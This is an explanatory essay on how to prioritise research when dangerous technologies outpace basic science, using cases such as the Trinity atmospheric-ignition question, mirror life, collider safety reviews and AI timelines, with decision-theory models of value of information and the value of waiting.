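# Setting research priorities in dangerous technologies while basic scientific questions are unanswered

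## Open questions, dangerous technology and three possible responses

Engineers can often build a technology before scientists know enough to say whether it is safe. Setting research priorities then means choosing which unanswered questions to study first, which projects to fund or hold back, and whether to continue the engineering in the meantime. Scientists and governments have faced these choices over nuclear weapons, splicing DNA between species, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. More recent cases are advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In each case, someone has argued that some of the possible harm would be irreversible.

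The first atomic bomb is an early example. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that this fusion would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, thought such a chain reaction very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not call ignition impossible (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, and Arthur Compton discussed the risk in the summer of 1942 and concluded that it needed further experiments. The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945 without any measurements of nitrogen fusion.

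A year later Teller, his fellow physicist Emil Konopinski and a technician, Cloyd Marvin, set out the theory in a classified report. They compared the rate at which burning air would lose energy as radiation with the rate at which fusion would produce it, and called the ratio of loss to production the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. Lacking data, they estimated the fusion rate from the size of a nitrogen nucleus and the theoretical chance that two nuclei would overcome their electrical repulsion. The ratio stayed above 1, though it shrank at high temperatures, and they made an exception for bombs much larger than those then under consideration. They noted "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for the measurements in the early 1950s, and found that nitrogen fused less readily than the report had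 assumed. Bethe, in the interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, remembered the calculations as having settled the question. They did hold up, but nobody could have confirmed in 1945 that they erred on the safe side.

### What makes a question open

Compressing a plutonium core evenly enough to detonate it was an engineering problem, because the designers knew what they wanted and could test whether they had it. How readily nitrogen fuses in very hot air was an open foundational question, meaning an unanswered question about how a technology or its effects work rather than how to build it. The designers could perfect the core without learning anything about nitrogen fusion until the bomb went off.

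AI developers are in a comparable position. They know how to train a model by adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data until it performs well. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists which training conditions reliably lead to one kind of system rather than another among the open questions of its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a philanthropic funder's research agenda for 2026, likens the development of the most advanced systems to alchemy. Funders have some interest in stressing the gaps they propose to fill, but the two lists of questions suggest that developers' ability to build AI systems has outpaced their ability to explain them.

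Some questions stay open only because nobody investigates them. BSE, or "mad cow disease", was identified in British cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry at first relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a review of past environmental and health hazards, research to check that belief began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. The government also kept citing a lack of evidence while nobody was looking for it, and experiments on whether cattle could catch the sheep disease scrapie, then the favoured explanation for BSE's origin, did not begin until 1996.

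The same review separates three conditions that everyday talk of "uncertainty" runs together:

- **Risk**: analysts know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. Asteroid impacts come close to this, since craters and telescope surveys show roughly how often bodies of a given size strike the Earth.
- **Uncertainty**: they know the outcomes but have no adequate basis for the probabilities. Smith and Stern (2011) put parts of climate science here, because models differ from the real climate in ways that leave researchers unable to attach useful probabilities to some outcomes.
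- **Ignorance**: some outcomes have not occurred to anyone. Before 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism by which chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans) could destroy ozone, nobody appreciated that an ozone hole was even possible.

Atmospheric ignition was a case of uncertainty. The physicists had identified the possible outcome and judged it improbable on theoretical grounds, but they had no measured reaction rate to support that judgement. They therefore knew which experiment they needed. Under ignorance, researchers do not know which outcome to test for, but they can still draw on what they know about a substance. CFCs were new to nature, lasted a long time and spread everywhere, and the European Environment Agency observes that chemists knew enough at the outset to foresee that any problem CFCs caused would take many years to go away.

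### Slowing, redirecting and guiding

Mirror life is an example of scientists responding to an open question by urging restraint. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars for work towards synthetic mirror cells. In December 2024 more than 30 scientists, including some of the grant's recipients, wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They worry that a mirror bacterium could evade key parts of the immune system and the viruses that normally prey on bacteria. Nobody knows whether it would spread, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the accompanying technical report uses the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times.

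One response is restraint, which means deliberately delaying, limiting or forgoing a line of research or engineering. A laboratory has to give up a result it might have been first to obtain. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who once hoped to help create mirror life, now argue against it. A funder has to stop paying for work towards the goal. Governments have the hardest part, because a single laboratory in another country could undo everyone else's restraint. A strategy by the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, therefore starts with talks between the United States and other scientific powers, especially China, and adds monitoring and verification.

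Redirecting the work changes what people study without necessarily reducing how much they study. A laboratory might keep making mirror-image molecules, which could yield drugs that the body breaks down slowly, without trying to build a self-reproducing mirror cell. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends roughly this division. Funders can write calls for proposals that favour the safer branch or protective work, as UK AISI and Schmidt Sciences do in AI. Redirecting work so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones is usually called differential technology development. Governments have to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* reports that mirror biology has no established mechanism for making that decision.

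The mildest response is to let the engineering continue and use the open questions to decide what to measure, in what order and with how much caution. This means running safety measurements alongside a laboratory's main work, as with Oak Ridge's accelerator, and preferably telling the staff what the measurements are for. Alexander Zucker, a physicist there, recalled that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the data mattered. Funders need some ranking of questions. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a research agenda on humanity's long-term future, picks out questions whose answers would probably greatly change one's view of what to do, which is a stricter test than scientific interest. Governments can turn such a ranking into policy, and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)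 sorts its priorities by policy area for that kind of use.

Guidance is the least demanding of the three responses and the easiest to ignore. The United States detonated its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, during the years of the Oak Ridge programme. Guidance is hard to distinguish from carrying on as before unless someone has decided beforehand which result would stop or change the next test.

### Three meanings of "slower"

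People who want a technology to develop more slowly may want inventions to come in a different order, change to be more gradual, or the technology to arrive later, and their reasons differ.

Order matters when some other invention would make the dangerous one safer. Benchtop DNA printers, which let a laboratory make genetic material without going to an outside supplier, are less worrying if good methods of screening for dangerous sequences already exist. It then doesn't matter whether the printers arrive in five years or fifty. Gradual change gives people more chances to notice a danger, and more time to study the technology once its eventual form is reasonably clear. A later date allows time for work that nobody has specified in advance, including the growth of norms and institutions. People who call for a long public discussion before anyone makes genetic edits that can be inherited rely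 largely on this last reason.

A policy can achieve one of these without the others. If a funder pays for screening software to be ready before the DNA printer, the order of arrival changes but the printer is not delayed. If governments ban the training of larger AI models for ten years but chip factories keep running, developers can use a decade's accumulated hardware at once when the ban ends. The more powerful systems would then arrive later than they would have without the ban, and quite possibly more suddenly.

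Some proposals aim at several at once. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of the group, Thomas Larsen, as wanting the development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The proposal therefore combines a later date with more gradual change. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the six authors, said the delay would give society more time to solve the problems involved, so the plan also depends on order, with the solutions coming before superintelligence. If few people worked on those problems during the delay, it would achieve little beyond the later date.

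### State risk and step risk

Whether delay reduces danger depends on how the danger arises. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised a distinction between state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, and step risk, which comes with an advance however fast people make it. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids to explain state risk. A large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it can happen. The entry's clearest example of a step is the creation of superintelligence. Postponing a step changes its danger only if people use the time to change how they take it.

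A small model makes the trade-off visible. Let *r* be the state risk in each year, *T* the number of years before the step, and *p* the risk of the step itself. If a successful step ends the state risk, the chance of coming through both is

(1 − *r*)^*T* × (1 − *p*).

If, to use invented figures, *r* is 0.1 per cent a year and *p* is 10 per cent, waiting ten more years adds about 1 per cent of state risk. The delay then reduces total risk only if the work done in those years lowers the step risk from 10 per cent to below about 9.1 per cent. If *r* is higher, the step risk has to fall further.

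The model assumes that the new technology removes the older dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers it possible that superintelligence would prevent all later catastrophes. It therefore counts the state risk that accumulates in the meantime, and exposure to the step risks of other technologies, among the disadvantages of delay. The assumption looks much weaker for mirror life. Nobody expects a mirror bacterium to protect against older dangers such as asteroid impacts, so waiting mainly means forgoing whatever scientific or practical use the organism might have.

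For AI, much depends on how large the present state risk is. Bostrom judged it low compared with the step risk from AI, so he thought rapid progress in computer hardware undesirable. In *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading-group series on his book, Kenzi Amodei offers a counter-consideration based on the "Great Filter", the supposed obstacle that would explain why humans see no other technological civilisations. If it still lies ahead, waiting may be more dangerous than it seems. *State vs. step risk* in effect supports Bostrom, reasoning that most of the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is man-made and that man-made risks tend to be steps. The claim that man-made risks tend to be steps is imprecise, since standing nuclear arsenals are man-made and the danger from them accumulates year by year.

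### Collingridge's dilemma

All three responses face a timing problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people can change it but do not know its harmful effects. By the time they know them, they can no longer easily change it. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

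The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses that control weakens for social reasons, as people and institutions adjust to a technology and groups with an interest in its survival gather around it. Control can also weaken for physical reasons. The cancers that asbestos dust causes appear decades after exposure, so, as the European Environment Agency remarks, many later deaths were already unavoidable by the time anyone could have acted on the evidence from the first ones.

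Asbestos is a weaker example than CFCs of the other half of the dilemma, early ignorance. Warnings about asbestos date from 1898, and it was possible to monitor workers' health, but no systematic monitoring followed. In a fair number of the agency's cases, somebody had adequate information long before regulators acted, but attention or willingness was lacking.

Mirror life departs from Collingridge's pattern both early and late in its development. RAND's researchers see few reliable early warning signs, so they have little confidence in adjusting the rules as experience accumulates. They also warn that containment may become impossible with the first successful experiment, in which case control would be lost rather than just harder. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. But the scientists who changed their minds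 did so without a mirror organism to observe, when they thought the capability was at least a decade away. They relied on existing experiments and established principles of immunology and ecology. How much people can know while change is still easy therefore seems to depend partly on how thoroughly they investigate.

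## When an unanswered question matters for safety

An open question matters for safety only if at least one possible answer would lead somebody to act differently, for instance by cancelling a test or adding a safeguard. Most of what scientists don't know about a technology wouldn't change anyone's decision. For example, a study may be good science but have no effect on a product's launch because the company will go ahead whatever the study finds.

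Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better they can expect a decision to turn out if they answer a question first. In the simplest case the answer is complete and certain:

value of perfect information = expected payoff when choosing after the answer − best expected payoff when choosing before it.

Suppose a technology is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5 per cent. Building it now has an expected value of (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5. Leaving it unbuilt is worth 0, so a developer who has to choose now should build. A developer who first learns whether the technology is safe will build only if it is, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Learning the answer before deciding is therefore worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. A developer should be willing to give up anything less than 5 to learn it, even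 though there is a 95 per cent chance that the answer will only confirm the plan to build.

The answer is worth most when the decision whether to build is close. With these payoffs its value peaks at about 9.1, when the chance of danger is one in eleven and building is exactly as good as not building. Above that chance, the developer would not build without an answer, so the answer is useful only because it might show that the technology is safe. Its value therefore falls as danger becomes more likely, and at a 50 per cent chance it is again 5.

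The formula leaves out the losses caused by delay and the possibility of learning only part of the answer. It also requires a probability of danger, which the physicists in the next two cases had trouble supplying.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The wartime question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere clearly mattered for safety. Oppenheimer warned Compton that the hydrogen in seawater might burn, as well as the nitrogen in the air. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending human life, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

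The people who raised the question also answered it. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight physicists at the Berkeley gathering of July 1942, among them Bethe, Teller and Konopinski. Bethe made the first calculation, checking whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. Konopinski and Teller later co-wrote the 1946 report usually known as LA-602.

LA-602 dealt with the missing measurements by exaggerating the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. One version of the calculation assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched, that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a high estimate, and that all this energy stayed where it was released. LA-602 also considered reactions between nitrogen and hydrogen, in case the explosion raised clouds of steam from the sea. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1.

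A worst-case argument of this kind can make an open question irrelevant to a decision without answering it. Nobody knew how readily nitrogen fused. But if the air would not burn even at the highest possible fusion rate, measuring the true rate could not have given anyone a reason to stop, though it would still have been of scientific interest.

That holds only if the assumptions really are the worst ones, and LA-602 allowed for a remote chance that burning might spread in some more complicated way than it had modelled. It also warned that a reaction which died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere catastrophically, a danger its safety factor did not measure. LA-602 also came a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. In October 1945 Teller told his fellow physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been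 extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.

According to a well-known story, the Manhattan Project had agreed on an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The story goes back to a 1959 article by Buck in *American Weekly*. In it, Compton appears to have been ready to call off the test if the odds of catastrophe were too high, and to have gone ahead because the calculated odds fell just below his limit. Even the figure is in doubt, because *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives it as three in a million and *Scientific American* as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

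Bethe rejected the story, but his reasons varied. In an exchange that began in 1975, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. When the physicist Adrian Kent asked him about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". He had been more guarded in his early testimony to the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee, where Time quoted him as calling ignition "extremely unlikely".

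Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected an account that made him look reckless with the future of humanity. This inference is fair but weak, since Compton died in 1962 and had little time to correct the account. If Compton did set a limit, it was useful to decide beforehand which answer would stop the test. But Kent found nothing in LA-602, the calculation Compton's colleagues published, from which anyone could derive a probability to compare with that limit.

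### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might produce strangelets, lumps of an unfamiliar kind of matter. He added that a disaster was "not plausible", but questions still spread through the media, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

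Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three feared disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The first was a change in empty space. If the vacuum is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light. The second was a microscopic black hole that would swallow the matter around it. The third was a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, that would convert ordinary nuclei into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. This third disaster would require four conditions: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the collider can make them, and they carry negative charge, so that they attract nuclei. The reviewers thought each of these conditions unlikely.

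Cosmic rays provided evidence that did not depend so heavily on theory. They are fast particles from space, and some carry more energy than any collider can supply. If high-energy collisions could destroy planets or the vacuum, those involving cosmic rays should have done so already. Physicists had estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us, while about 2 × 10^11 were planned at RHIC. Dividing the second number by the first limits the chance of RHIC causing a vacuum disaster to about 2 × 10^−36.

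CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used the same argument for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 sufficiently energetic cosmic rays have struck the Earth, equivalent to running the LHC's whole experimental programme about a hundred thousand times.

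The Earth and the Moon have survived cosmic rays, but that doesn't settle what would happen at a collider, because the collision products move at different speeds. A cosmic ray strikes stationary matter, so whatever it creates keeps travelling fast. In a collider two beams meet head-on, and the products may be almost at rest. A fast strangelet might break up in lunar rock before it could do damage, and a fast black hole without electric charge might pass straight through the Earth, whereas slow ones could stay in the Earth.

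For strangelets, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999) looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, some would move slowly and end up in newly forming stars, which would then explode. The paper used the observed rate of stellar explosions to derive an upper limit of 2 × 10^−8 on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten years. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before it reached a star.

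RHIC's results later narrowed both gaps. Its collisions resembled a furnace at around 1.6 trillion degrees, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making a strangelet in them to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace. The spread of particle speeds also supported the assumptions behind the Moon argument. These results were useful evidence for the LHC, but they could not have informed the decision to start RHIC, because physicists got them by running it.

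### Black holes that refuse to evaporate

The argument that particle colliders would not create dangerous black holes changed several times. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) reports that in 1999 physicists gave assurances that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001 two groups of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group concluded that any black hole would vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes should evaporate. A year later a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it. Nearly all physicists accept Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed it.

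In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed that black holes do not evaporate but do lose their electric charge, although the process that would remove the charge depends on principles much like those behind evaporation. Danger from neutral black holes is harder to rule out, because charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago, and both have survived.

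What happens next depends on another open question, the distance at which extra dimensions would start to affect gravity. If it is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the life of the solar system. If it is larger, the growth could be dangerously fast. But cosmic rays would have made the same black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and such fast growth would have destroyed stars that astronomers can see are more than a billion years old. By this argument Giddings and Mangano excluded any distance above about 15 ångströms. The two ranges overlap, so every distance that would endanger the Earth is ruled out by the old stars, and this decision could be made without knowing the actual distance.

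Giddings and Mangano took the worst case at each uncertain step, assuming that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a dense star. LA-602 had used the same method, but Giddings and Mangano had better data and could check their result against real stars. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga still disputed their conclusion, and Johnson notes that they answered only some of his points before the LHC started.

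### How small a limit is small enough?

The early RHIC papers also overstated how reassuring their risk limits were. Kent multiplied the limits by a world population of six billion. The limit of 2 × 10^−8 then allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the highest of Jaffe and colleagues' revised limits, 10^−5, allows 60,000. He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who helped derive the 2 × 10^−8 limit, called the multiplication "absurd". But some calculation of this kind is needed to compare an unlikely catastrophe with an ordinary one.

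These are upper limits, as Kent stressed, and the true risk may well be zero. But in the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues had described a limit of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew the reassurance and said they were not judging what risk would be acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, added that the weaknesses he had found in the astronomical evidence did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets.

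### In court

Opponents of the LHC sued to stop it in *Sancho v. Department of Energy*. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed the suit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, finding the feared harm too speculative to give the plaintiff standing. Neither court had to decide whether the physicists were right about the risk.

Judges can halt dangerous activities. Johnson quotes an American ruling of 1946 about coal mining beneath a railway, which held that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But in 1997 the Hawaii court that later dismissed the LHC suit used estimated costs and probabilities when it refused to block the launch of the Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium.

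Colliders are harder to judge than plutonium. An assessor may need facts that only the experiment can supply, such as the number of dimensions. Most people who understand the physics work for the laboratory, or know or work with people who do. Johnson describes all five members of CERN's 2008 review group as CERN theorists, although the review lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow. John Ellis, another member, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion", but granted that the community had a right to see CERN demonstrate its case. If he was right, the reviews had no value of information for CERN, though they may have been valuable to an anxious public.

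Johnson proposes that judges who cannot check the physics should examine the conditions in which the experts reached their view. They could ask whose careers depend on the result and how many judgement calls the safety argument relies on. This would help a court decide how far to trust a safety assessment, but an expert with a stake in the result can still be correct. Johnson does not conclude that the LHC is dangerous.

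### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A safety calculation can also mislead in a way that has nothing to do with motives. When experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, they mean one in a billion if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the chance that it isn't. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

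P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the probability of catastrophe calculated from the argument is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

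One in a thousand is a plausible guess for the rate of serious flaws in scientific papers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. Physics may have a lower rate, but the RHIC argument based on exploding stars needed around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent, far higher than the risk the argument was meant to limit.

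Nuclear physicists made an error of this kind in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The Los Alamos designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because their model left out a contribution from lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The underlying theory was sound, but the model was too narrow. LA-602 had left open much the same possibility for the atmosphere.

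The RHIC safety case had a flaw too, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their corrected limit on the risk, which uses the rate at which planets formed, was still below one in a trillion per year. The flaw therefore gave no reason to shut RHIC down, but nobody could have known that before redoing the calculation.

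When the calculated risk is one in a billion, an error in the calculation is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other value is higher. For a moderate probability, the error could just as easily go in either direction.

Ord and colleagues then applied the correction to the LHC. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of destroying the Earth has to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They saw no grounds for assuming a figure that low without further argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the safety report.

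### The physicists' reply

The RHIC reviewers had answered worries of this sort in advance. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They saw no reason to expect the laws of physics to break down in conditions only slightly different from those already explored, and RHIC could be dangerous only if several separate theoretical arguments failed at once. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz similarly observed that somebody can invent a special hypothesis to escape any argument.

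Nima Arkani-Hamed, defending the LHC, told the *New York Times* that quantum mechanics gave the collider a minuscule chance of making dragons that might eat us. Johnson objects that the critics had named a mechanism, black holes, which the LHC might produce according to published theory, and had not relied on the bare possibility of anything happening. Ord and colleagues make a similar distinction when they consider whether their correction would rule out dropping a pencil. With no plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to end the world than holding on to it, so the two risks cancel out.

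A better reply is that catastrophe could be very unlikely even if the argument is flawed. An error in the cosmic-ray calculation would remove one reason for confidence, but it would leave the others intact and would not affect whether negatively charged strangelets exist. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, allowing for a flaw adds only one in a trillion to the experts' original figure, which barely changes it. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this conditional chance should be. Their figure of one in a million therefore shows how fragile a calculated one in a billion is, but it is not an estimate of the risk from any real collider.

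The same formula can be used to estimate what further checking could achieve. If a second team reaches the same conclusion by an independent route, also with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, both arguments will fail only one time in a million. The total risk in the example then drops from about one in a million to about two in a billion. But complete independence is hard to get. The astronomical limits for RHIC depended on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and move, so, as Kent warned, a mistake in the theory might undermine both kinds of argument at once.

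## The case for waiting: irreversible harm and the value of learning first

The case for waiting is that a second safety check, or an experiment that might answer an open question, can be worth the delay if the next step cannot be undone.

Economists first made the case for waiting in work on wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop land when nobody yet knew how much people would later value it in its natural state. An owner who waits can still dam a valley next year, but one who has flooded it can't get it back. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more should therefore give preservation some extra weight, a form of option value, even if the planner cares only about the average outcome. Claude Henry described the same asymmetry that year in *Investment Decisions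 Under Uncertainty* and named it the irreversibility effect.

For a dangerous technology, the argument needs four premises:

1. If the technology turns out to be dangerous, nobody can undo the harm.
2. Waiting will teach people something about whether it is dangerous.
3. They will still be able to act on what they learn.
4. The delay costs less than the lesson is worth.

Few changes are absolutely irreversible. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change "practically irreversible" if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Nuclear weapons meet this standard. A government can dismantle a warhead, but the invention changed how great powers weigh the risks of going to war with each other.

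Delaying a technology teaches people little unless they use the time for research. In the three years between the first worries about atmospheric ignition and the Trinity test, nobody measured nitrogen fusion. People also have to be able to act on what they learn. If a rival builds the technology in the meantime, or if investors and customers have come to depend on it, evidence of danger may not change what anyone does.

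Delay does harm beyond depriving people of benefits. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that slower AI research adds state risk because it spreads the same gains in capability over more months, although it also gives safety research more time at each level of capability.

### How much a delay has to teach

Take again the technology that is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, with a 5 per cent chance of danger. Building it now has an expected value of 4.5. Suppose that waiting one period scales every payoff by 0.9. If the developer is sure to learn during the wait whether the technology is dangerous, and builds it only if it is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, nearly twice as much as building now. If the developer learns nothing and builds it anyway, waiting is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05.

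Let *s* be the chance that waiting reveals the answer. Then

value of waiting = 8.55*s* + 4.05(1 − *s*) = 4.05 + 4.5*s*.

This is more than 4.5 when *s* is more than 0.1, so the developer should wait if the chance of an answer is better than 10 per cent, even though the technology is probably safe. The threshold is low because a fruitless delay loses only 0.45, while an answer is worth 4.5.

More generally, waiting pays when

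*s* > ((1 − *D*) / *D*) × (*V* / *H*),

where *D* is the factor by which delay scales the payoffs, *V* is the value of building now, and *H* is the expected harm from building now (here 0.05 × 100 = 5). The formula holds as long as *V* is positive, since otherwise the developer would not build without an answer anyway. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Assumption changed | Chance of an answer that makes waiting worthwhile |
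|---|---|
| None | above 10 per cent |
| Delay costs 20 per cent of every payoff | above 22.5 per cent |
| Delay costs 50 per cent of every payoff | above 90 per cent |
| The chance of danger is 2 per cent | above 43 per cent |
| The chance of danger is 1 per cent | above 99 per cent |
| The loss if dangerous is 50 | above 31 per cent |
| A warning would stop the project only half the time | above 20 per cent |

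With a 1 per cent chance of danger, waiting is justified only if it is almost certain to produce an answer. Developers still need to consider unlikely disasters, because a larger loss makes waiting easier to justify. If the loss is 500 instead of 100, the required chance of getting an answer falls back to about 11 per cent, since the expected harm is again 5.

The factor of 0.9 also shrinks the possible harm, which assumes that a disaster next year matters less than one today. Someone who rejects that assumption and discounts only the benefits needs a 19 per cent chance of an answer to justify waiting. Refusing to discount the disaster weakens the case for waiting, because postponing the disaster without preventing it then has no value.

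Research can justify a delay even if it gives only a partial answer. Suppose a test detects only some dangerous technologies but never raises a false alarm. The developer would build the technology without the test, so only a warning changes the decision, and the test justifies the delay if it detects more than 10 per cent of dangerous cases. But even a test that detects every danger isn't worth waiting for if it wrongly flags more than about 47 per cent of safe technologies.

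Whether the developer ever stops waiting depends on what can be inferred from the absence of a warning. Suppose that in each period the test has a 50 per cent chance of catching a danger that exists. After one period without a warning, the estimated chance of danger falls from 5 to about 2.6 per cent, and another wait is still worthwhile. After a second, it falls to 1.3 per cent, and the developer should build. If the absence of a warning is uninformative, however, the estimate stays at 5 per cent, so a developer who was right to wait once is right to wait again, and the pause can continue indefinitely without anyone making a mistake.

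All of this depends on the harm being permanent. Suppose instead that building the technology reveals quickly whether it is dangerous, and that withdrawing it then undoes part of the harm. If withdrawal undoes more than 81 per cent of the harm, building at once is better than waiting, even if waiting is certain to give the answer.

### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, showed that expecting to learn more does not always justify more caution today, although these calculations might suggest that it does. In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the eventual damage depends on how much they consume over two periods. Carbon dioxide works roughly like this because it stays in the air for a long time. They compared two societies with the same beliefs about the danger,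 only one of which expects better scientific information before the second period, and asked which should consume less now.

A society that expects information can adapt to it. If the news is bad, it will cut back later, so it has less need to make sacrifices before it knows whether they are necessary. But if the news is good, it will consume more, so its future exposure looks riskier today than that of a society whose plans never change. That risk is a reason to hold something back now. Gollier and colleagues call waiting to cut back "learn then act" and cutting back now "act then learn".

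They found that better information justifies more caution today only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. If *v* is the utility, or satisfaction, that people get from consumption, the condition is

−*v*‴ / *v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″ / *v*′),

where each prime marks a derivative. Risk aversion, the fraction on the right, measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence, on the left, measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. The two can come apart, since somebody may hate gambles but not respond to an uncertain income by saving more. The condition says that the urge to save has to be more than twice as strong as the dislike of risk.

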